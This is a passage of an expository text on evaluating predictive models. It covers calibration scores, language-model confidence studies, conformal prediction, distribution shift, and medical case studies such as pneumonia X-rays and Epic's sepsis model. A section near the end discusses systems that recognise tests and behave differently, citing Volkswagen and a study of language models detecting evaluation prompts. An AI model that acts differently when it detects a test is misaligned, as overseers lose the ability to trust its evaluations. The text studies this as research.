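CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where y is the actual temperature and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. CRPS is also proper, and it is in the same units as the temperature. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the size of the error. Suppose one model forecasts exactly 20° and another gives a bell curve centred on 20° with a standard deviation of 2°. If the temperature turns out to be 23°, the first scores 3.0 and the second 2.0. If it is exactly 20°, the first scores 0 and the second 0.47, a small penalty for its unnecessary caution.

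### Why binned estimates go wrong

ECE is hard to estimate because the result depends on the width of the bins. Suppose a model forecasts a 72% chance of rain on 100 days, of which 78 are rainy, and a 78% chance on another 100, of which 72 are rainy. A bin from 70% to 80% has an average stated probability of 75% and an observed frequency of 75%, so its gap is zero even though both forecasts are off by six points. Narrower bins would reveal the error, but they contain fewer cases, so chance can produce gaps even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model says 80% in 20 cases, the observed frequency will on average be 7 points away from 80%. These gaps don't cancel between bins, because ECE counts each one as positive.

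*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives separate limits on the errors that binning and small samples cause in estimates of calibration error. The small-sample error can be serious in practice. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the usual estimate is large even for a perfectly calibrated model. This excess can differ between models and so distort comparisons. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) subtracts an approximation of it.

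A newer method, *V-ECE* (2026), replaces the bins with a learned function that predicts how to correct each stated probability. The estimate of the average gap will be right as long as the function correctly identifies whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in each case, even if it gets the size of the correction wrong.

The Brier score needs no bins. Since it is an average of losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound for held-out data applies to it with the same margin as for an error rate. But it measures more than calibration, so a model can improve its score just by being right more often.

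### Image models since 2017

In 2005, researchers found that small neural networks were well calibrated, but Guo and colleagues showed that the larger image classifiers of 2017 were usually overconfident. These classifiers typically had an ECE between 4 and 10 points. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 points on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The likely cause was that once a network classified nearly all its training images correctly, further training could still reduce the loss by making the probabilities more extreme. In one run, the network's test error rate fell from 29% to 27% while its logarithmic score got worse.

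Temperature scaling largely fixed this miscalibration. A classifier calculates a number called a logit for each class and makes the class's probability proportional to e raised to that logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number T, chosen to give the best logarithmic score on held-out cases. If two classes have logits of 3 and 0, the first gets a probability of 95%, which falls to 82% when T = 2. The same class still has the highest logit, so accuracy doesn't change. The 110-layer network's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 16.5 to 1.3 points. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters overfitted the held-out cases and raised the ECE to 25.5 points.

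*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some of the most accurate image models were by then also among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that later models were underconfident, unlike the overconfident models of 2017. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its probabilities were too low, giving it an ECE of 9.4 points. An older vision transformer classified only 81.8% correctly but had an ECE of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 points and the transformer's to 2.1.

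Recalibration became less reliable when the images changed. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set by Recht and colleagues, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. Shifts generally make a model more confident relative to its accuracy, which partly offsets any existing underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence, so it no longer offsets the effect of the shift. On the most heavily corrupted images, EVA, one of the newer models, had an ECE 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it.

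Hekler and colleagues also tested models on four kinds of medical image and found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on photographs will also be well calibrated on medical scans.

### Language models before and after further training

People can get a probability from a language model by reading the probability it gives each possible next word, asking the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer, or asking it to state its confidence in words or numbers. These methods can give quite different results, so a calibration figure applies only to the model and method used to produce it.

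In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question from a language model, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered directly. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

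One explanation for why base models are calibrated is that they are trained to predict text using the logarithmic score. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could improve its score by shifting some probability to other answers. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. This condition tends to fail when a model reasons through a hard problem step by step, because it can't predict where the reasoning will lead. Base models that reasoned this way on school arithmetic were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but made up much less than 100% of the sample.

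Developers then train base models further to follow instructions and give answers people like, which usually damages calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In the usual chat format, the tuned versions were right more often than the base models (73% against 68%), but their average ECE was higher (0.22 against 0.06). Most of the damage came from the training itself, but the chat format added to it. The tuned models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user supplied the same answer, by 16 to 27 points depending on how they were asked.

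Training that rewards only correct answers creates overconfidence because it favours always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right 52% of the time, while one that always gives A is right 60% of the time. If confidence is measured by how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, the second model's confidence in A is 100%. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this kind of change in Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. As it trained on mathematics problems, its average confidence on competition questions rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew.

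*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) blames benchmarks for poor calibration. Most benchmarks measure only accuracy and score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for them have no reason to preserve calibration.

Adding a proper score to the reward can prevent much of the damage. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence q after each answer, and gave it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer and giving it low confidence. It could gain this way under the logarithmic score, because a certainly wrong answer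 with a confidence of zero would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a confidence of 50% would earn about −0.19 on average.

On questions that require combining several passages, this reward gave an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21, still far from calibrated but much better than the 0.46 from training on correctness alone.

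Ma and colleagues found that this combined reward did reduce accuracy on mathematics. They showed that when a model is overconfident, a training step that improves its accuracy tends to worsen its calibration. This is consistent with the p² result, which concerns the best possible model rather than the training process. Ma and colleagues instead train the answer and the confidence statement separately, which reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 and kept the accuracy gains of ordinary training.

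### What current models' stated confidence is worth

The gap between models is large. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place and time. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than stating 50% confidence every time.

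Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several models on 102 chart-reading questions. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89% on average and answering 97% correctly.

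Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions. When Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult academic questions, first appeared in 2025, models answered fewer than 10% correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. Contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, so the collection was biased towards those models' mistakes, including confident ones. Calibration has improved since, but it does not simply track accuracy. Two recent models on the leaderboard both answer about 46.5% of the questions correctly, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 points.

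Open research problems are harder still. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. On the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, it gave an average probability of 62% but settled nine (10%), for a Brier score of 0.351.

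The model's probabilities were still informative. The model settled 3 of the 61 problems it had rated below 70%, 3 of the 17 it had rated in the 70s, and 3 of the 8 in the 80s. A mathematician could use the probabilities to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would settle. The list contained only problems the model had rated highly, so it probably included many the model had overrated, and the result doesn't show how the model would do on problems someone else chose.

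Training a model to predict its own accuracy can fail to calibrate it on subjects outside its training data. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models this way on factual questions. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their true accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others. A model that always gives the same wrong answer would therefore be confident in it. Its users need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's own probabilities being right.

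### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, provides such protection. It turns any model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The share of cases in which the set contains the right answer is called its coverage. The simplest version is split conformal prediction:

1. Train the model, then take n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
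2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the answer y fits the model's prediction for x badly. For a number, this could be the size of the error, |y − f(x)|. For a class, it could be 1 minus the probability the model gives it.
3. Calculate the score of each calibration case, using its right answer, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the share α of misses to allow, and let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Let q̂ be the k-th smallest score. If k is greater than n, set q̂ to infinity.
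5. For a new case x, the prediction set contains every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂.

Suppose someone has a neural network that predicts a pendulum's period and tests it on 19 new swings, with α = 0.1. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so q̂ is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 0.03 seconds and the network predicts 2.01 seconds for the next swing, the prediction interval runs from 1.98 to 2.04 seconds.

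The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. Given exchangeability and no ties, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores (ties can only increase coverage). The interval contains the true period exactly when the new score is among the 18 smallest, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up.

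This argument holds regardless of how the model works or how accurate it is. An inaccurate model makes large errors on the calibration cases, so its intervals are wide. They still cover the truth at the stated rate but are of little use. With fewer than nine calibration cases, a 90% interval has to include every possible answer.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets someone might have drawn. With 19 cases, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and about one set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about 0.9 points. A user who wants reliable coverage from a single calibration set therefore needs more cases than the formula's minimum.

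### Coverage for one patient

Like an average error rate, average coverage can hide poor results for a group such as children. What a doctor would like is 90% coverage for each patient, given everything the scan shows:

Pr(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x,

where C(x) is the prediction set.

If inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, no useful method can guarantee for every population that its prediction sets contain the true answer 90% of the time at each exact input. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) credits Vovk and colleagues with showing in 2005 that any method with this guarantee must give trivial sets. If the answer is a number, the expected length of the set is infinite at almost every input. One method that satisfies the guarantee ignores the input and returns all possible answers 90% of the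 time and none the other 10%.

The data almost certainly contain no case with exactly the same input as the new one, so they can't rule out a population that is the same everywhere else but has a completely different answer in a tiny region around that input. A prediction set guaranteed to work for every such population has to include every answer. A derivation like the pendulum's avoids this problem by giving a reason to think that the period changes smoothly with the angle, but that is an assumption about the world, and the guarantee was supposed to hold without any.

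In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) looked for weaker guarantees that might still be useful. One is 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, with no need to name the groups in advance. Sets with 99% coverage overall achieve this, because even if all the misses fall within one such group, they make up at most a tenth of it. But 99% sets can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues showed that no method can do much better without further assumptions.

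Groups named beforehand are easier to protect. The tester calculates a separate q̂ for each group, such as adults and children, from that group's calibration cases, and the proof then applies within each group. For a patient who belongs to several groups, the tester can use the largest of those groups' q̂ values.

This brings back the generality problem, because narrow groups contain few cases. If the calibration set contains only two nine-year-old girls with an earlier fracture, the 90% prediction set for the next such girl includes every diagnosis. A tester can also widen the intervals where errors seem likely to be larger, by dividing each error by an estimate of its likely size. This often evens out coverage, but coverage is still guaranteed only on average.

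### When the data drift

If conditions change after calibration, the new case is not exchangeable with the old ones, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds. Several methods replace exchangeability with a different assumption.

In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to reweight the calibration cases to match a new mix of inputs. If children make up 10% of the calibration set but 30% of the patients the model is used on, each child's score counts three times as much as before and each adult's counts 7/9 as much. The method assumes that the tester knows the new mix and that the relationship between scans and correct answers hasn't changed. In practice the tester usually has to estimate the weights, and errors in them weaken the guarantee.

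Another approach gives recent calibration cases more weight than old ones. It allows for gradual change of any kind, but coverage can fall below 90%, and the shortfall depends on how much the data have changed, which users seldom know.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that makes no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts α after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

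where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer at step t and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With a target of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The adjustments balance when there are nine successes for every miss. After 10,000 cases, the overall share of misses is guaranteed to be within about one percentage point of 10%, even if an adversary chooses the data.

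This method requires the right answer to arrive soon after each prediction, which happens when forecasting tomorrow's temperature but often not when making a diagnosis. It also guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. If conditions change suddenly, the sets may miss the right answer many times in a row before they grow large enough. Later successes can restore the average, but they don't help the people whose cases the sets missed.

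## Tests on data from other places, times and conditions

A model can make no errors on a held-out test at one hospital and then fail at another because the mix of cases is different. Suppose a certain kind of scan makes up 0.1% of cases at the first hospital and 40% at the second, and the model misreads every scan of this kind and no others. Its true error rate is then 0.1% at the first hospital and 40% at the second. A random test of 1,000 cases at the first hospital has a 37% chance of containing no such scan, in which case the model would get a perfect score. The error bound from the held-out test is still valid, but only for the first hospital's population.

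In medical research, internal validation tests a model on new cases from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while external validation tests it on cases from elsewhere. External validation estimates the error rate for one more population, but doesn't guarantee a similar rate in others.

### Why the cases change

In 2023, Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote classified the threats to a model's robustness. A model is robust if its performance stays fairly stable when conditions change. Grote and colleagues explain that the setting determines which changes a model has to withstand and how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable, because errors do more harm in some fields than in others.

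Some shifts in the data happen whether or not anyone uses the model. As the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many early symptoms lost their predictive value, so a model that had learned them from the first patients would have become less accurate.

Other shifts come from using the model itself, an effect researchers call performativity. Governments use epidemic forecasts to decide when to lift lockdowns, and those decisions change the epidemic. In a hospital, an alarm may lead doctors to treat a patient early enough to prevent the predicted illness, and the records will then show a false alarm. If doctors prevented the illness after every alarm, every alarm would look false. Test data from before the hospital adopted the model can't reveal this effect.

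A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in other settings. A model that relies on one has learned the wrong thing, and testing it on data where the shortcut no longer works exposes the fault. For example, X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. A network may learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Testing at another hospital might not reveal this shortcut either, because doctors everywhere use drains.

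Finally, an attacker can search for tiny changes to an input that cause a large error. These adversarial attacks can leave an image looking the same to a person. They work partly because small changes to many pixels can add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of equal size. If random noise shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the score changes in proportion to √n. If an attacker matches the direction of each shift to the sign of its weight, none of the effects cancel, and the score changes in proportion to n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the chosen shifts are about 388 times as effective as random ones. Neural networks often behave roughly like weighted sums over very small changes. Grote and colleagues report that most researchers attribute the errors to predictive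 features in the data that networks detect and people can't see. A random sample of ordinary images will almost never include an attacker's image, so a held-out error rate applies only where nobody is trying to cause errors.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) provided early evidence on how medical networks perform at other hospitals. The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUCs, all on images not used in training.

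| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on images from one hospital did significantly worse on images from the other. Neither did significantly worse on images from Indiana, but those included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop. The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

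The pooled score of 0.931 overstates how well the network could find pneumonia at any of the hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. AUC is the share of pairs, one patient with pneumonia and one without, in which the network ranks the patient with pneumonia higher. In roughly three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so a network could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone would score 0.861. The network was no worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana than within Mount Sinai or the NIH.

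A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Hiding the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

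They then varied the strength of the shortcut. Each training population had 10,000 patients from each of the two sources and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both sources had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those sources and 0.641 in Indiana. That last score is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.73, but the pattern fits the shortcut explanation well. Strengthening the shortcut raised the internal score and made it a worse guide to performance in Indiana.

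Training and testing a model at a single hospital doesn't remove such clues. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's images with black and white reversed. Their pneumonia rates also differed, at 41% and 33%. Zech and colleagues discovered the difference in the images only when they looked through them by hand.

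### Equal scores from different models

Networks trained in the same way on the same data can also rely on shortcuts to different degrees, and a held-out test may not distinguish them. This is a case of underspecification, the problem Duede raised about track records. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues studied it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

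One of their examples is an explicit model of an epidemic. At first, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows as e^((β − γ)t), where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, γ is the rate of recovery and t is time. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − γ. A version of the model with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day predicts the same early growth, 0.2 per day, as one with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, so both would do equally well on held-out cases from the first weeks. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 9%. The equations show in advance that early data can't settle which version is right, whereas with a neural network someone has to find this out by testing.

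D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies' accuracy was almost the same on ordinary ImageNet photographs but varied much more on some distorted ones, such as pixelated photographs. Networks for detecting diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

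A developer who trains one network gets one of these copies by chance and can't tell from its held-out score which kind it is. Stress tests, which measure performance under deliberately changed conditions, can help the developer choose between copies. How reliable that choice is depends on how closely the test conditions match those in which the model will be used.

### A sepsis model at hundreds of hospitals

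Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

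In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

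Epic disputed the study, partly over how to determine which patients had sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but considered billing codes too imprecise to matter to a hospital or its patients. Two tests done in good faith can therefore give different results for the same model if they use different labels.

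The 2018 model was a form of logistic regression and simple enough to understand, but it was a black box because Epic kept it secret. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients they already suspected had one, which is no use as an early warning.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports external AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A follow-up study, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

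Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it prospectively on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way.

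| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86, so this time the developer's figures held up fairly well. The new version also beat the old one at every site. But the same score meant different things at different hospitals, even after the local adjustment. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, while Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

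The AUCs also leave out some patients. Epic advises against using the score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The result also depends on what the tester counts as a case. The AUCs in the table are per patient, so they count a patient as detected if the score rises high enough at any time before sepsis begins. A nurse, however, has to respond to one score at a particular moment. For the second version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. At the four sites Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

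Performativity also complicates these results. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. An alarm could prompt doctors to order both, which would help make the alarm correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels and all four sites had already been using alarms from the old version. A cleaner design would have run both versions on the same patients without showing doctors the alarms, but the hospitals were relying on the alarms for patient care.

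### Benchmark scores and office work

Language models, which users mostly choose by benchmark scores, show the same gap between test and use. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task.

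A month earlier, the index had been a better predictor of performance on the work tasks. The predecessors of these two models also had similar index scores, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that both averaged 65% on the work tasks. They say benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work because benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for them, and real tasks also require a model to gather context and use tools.

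Any single index also hides differences between kinds of task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company choosing a programming assistant by overall score would have picked the wrong model, if the software benchmarks resembled its own work.

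Epoch's tasks have the same limitation for anyone outside Epoch. The October test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), all from one research organisation. A 17-point difference on that test is good evidence that the index doesn't establish which model is better at work, but weaker evidence about which one a law firm should use.

### When the tests contain no snow

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly testers can go wrong if a condition is rare in testing and common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose test drives include very little snow, although the buyer lives in a snowy region. Let ε be the probability of snow in a test drive and δ the probability of snow in use. Let L be the difference between the car's average loss in snow and elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of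 estimating the risk in use from m random test drives, there is a car for which the estimate is wrong on average by at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The argument compares two cars:

1. The cars behave identically except in snow. One has the same average loss in snow as elsewhere, and the other's is higher by L. Their risks in use therefore differ by δL.
2. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the test drives has snow. The results then give no information about which car the tester has, so any estimate based on them has to serve for both.
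3. No single estimate can be close to two numbers that are δL apart. If it is right for one car, it is wrong by δL for the other.

Suppose one test drive in 10,000 has snow, the tester makes 1,000 drives, half of all drives in use have snow, and L is 0.8. The chance that the test contains no snow is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. The two cars' risks differ by 0.4, so the formula gives a lower bound on the average error of 0.1 × 0.905, or about 9 percentage points. This bound is conservative. In a test without snow, the estimate's errors for the two cars must add up to at least 0.4, so they average at least 0.2, which doubles the bound to about 18 points.

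Making more random drives is inefficient, because the tester would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of encountering snow even once, and would learn little from one snowy drive about the average loss in snow. The tester could instead make 500 of the 1,000 drives in snow and 500 elsewhere, but would have to know beforehand that snow matters. With that split, the tests match the conditions of use, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 points at 95% confidence.

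The bound describes the worst case, in which behaviour on dry roads is no guide to behaviour in snow. A real car that brakes badly in rain will probably brake badly in snow too, but this inference needs an assumption about the car that the test results don't provide. An explicit model can provide it. Once the brakes are applied, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ measures the tyres' grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h that is about 14 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and about 49 metres on snow with μ = 0.2. An engineer who has measured the grip on snow can predict the stopping distance there without testing the car in snow.

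### Models that can recognise a test

Tests are weaker evidence if the system can detect them and behave differently. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but only for a mode the cars rarely used on the road.

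In terms of the snow example, ordinary use is then a condition that never occurs in testing, so ε = 0. The factor (1 − ε)^m equals 1 for any number of tests m, so repeating the test thousands of times doesn't improve the estimate. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a language model learns from text that includes many exam questions and may have learned to respond to them differently from ordinary requests.

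Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, measured how well 11 freely downloadable language models could tell test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. Each model classified 400 prompts, half of each kind. Accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy didn't simply increase with size. The 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 did best, while the 27-billion version was right only 50.7% of the time. Signals inside the models usually separated the two kinds of prompt better than the models' answers did.

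All 11 models are small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how well leading models can recognise a test. It also doesn't show that any of the 11 behaves differently when it recognises one. That would require comparing a model's behaviour on requests that differ only in whether they contain signs of a test. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using real requests from past users and the same tools and instructions as in ordinary use.

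### Matching the tests to the use

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to test the model on cases from the population where people will use it. A hospital can run a model on its current patients without showing doctors the scores, then compare its predictions with the eventual diagnoses. This restores the conditions for the held-out bound, at least until the patients or the equipment change. Hiding the scores keeps them from influencing the diagnoses, but it also means the test can't show what will happen once doctors start to act on the scores.

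When the question is whether a model will work at hospitals in general, the sample size is the number of hospitals, so thousands of patients at four hospitals give a sample of only four. If a model performs acceptably at four randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 53% of all hospitals, according to the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 5% would take 59 randomly chosen hospitals without a failure. The hospitals in published studies are seldom a random sample, since they are often research centres.

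Stress tests need fewer cases because testers use knowledge of the field to choose them. A radiologist might suggest images from another manufacturer's scanner, images of children, or images with the metal token covered. If covering the token changes the prediction, the model depends on something other than the patient's lungs. But people can only test for conditions they think of, and Zech and colleagues hadn't suspected that one department's images had reversed colours. Inspecting a model's inner workings can suggest other conditions to test. Grote and colleagues describe making models robust as trial and error, and point out that people often know too little about the causes in a field to tell whether relying on a feature makes a model more or less robust.

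If nobody can collect new labelled cases, testers can sometimes reweight the old ones. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the test population and q(x) its probability in use. The risk in use is then

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

In the earlier example, a model misread scans from 2% of 900 adults and 30% of 100 children. Reweighting these results for a hospital where half the patients are children gives an estimated error rate of 16%, compared with 4.8% in the original test. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on the 100 children. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 reweighted cases are about as informative as 360 cases drawn directly from the new population.

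Like the reweighting of calibration cases, the formula assumes that the relationship between scans and right answers stays the same. This may not have held in the pneumonia study, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive even when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Reweighting also can't help with a condition missing from the test. If the test included no snowy drives, there are none to give more weight. Estimating q(x) is easy for the proportion of children but very hard for everything that distinguishes one hospital's scans from another's.

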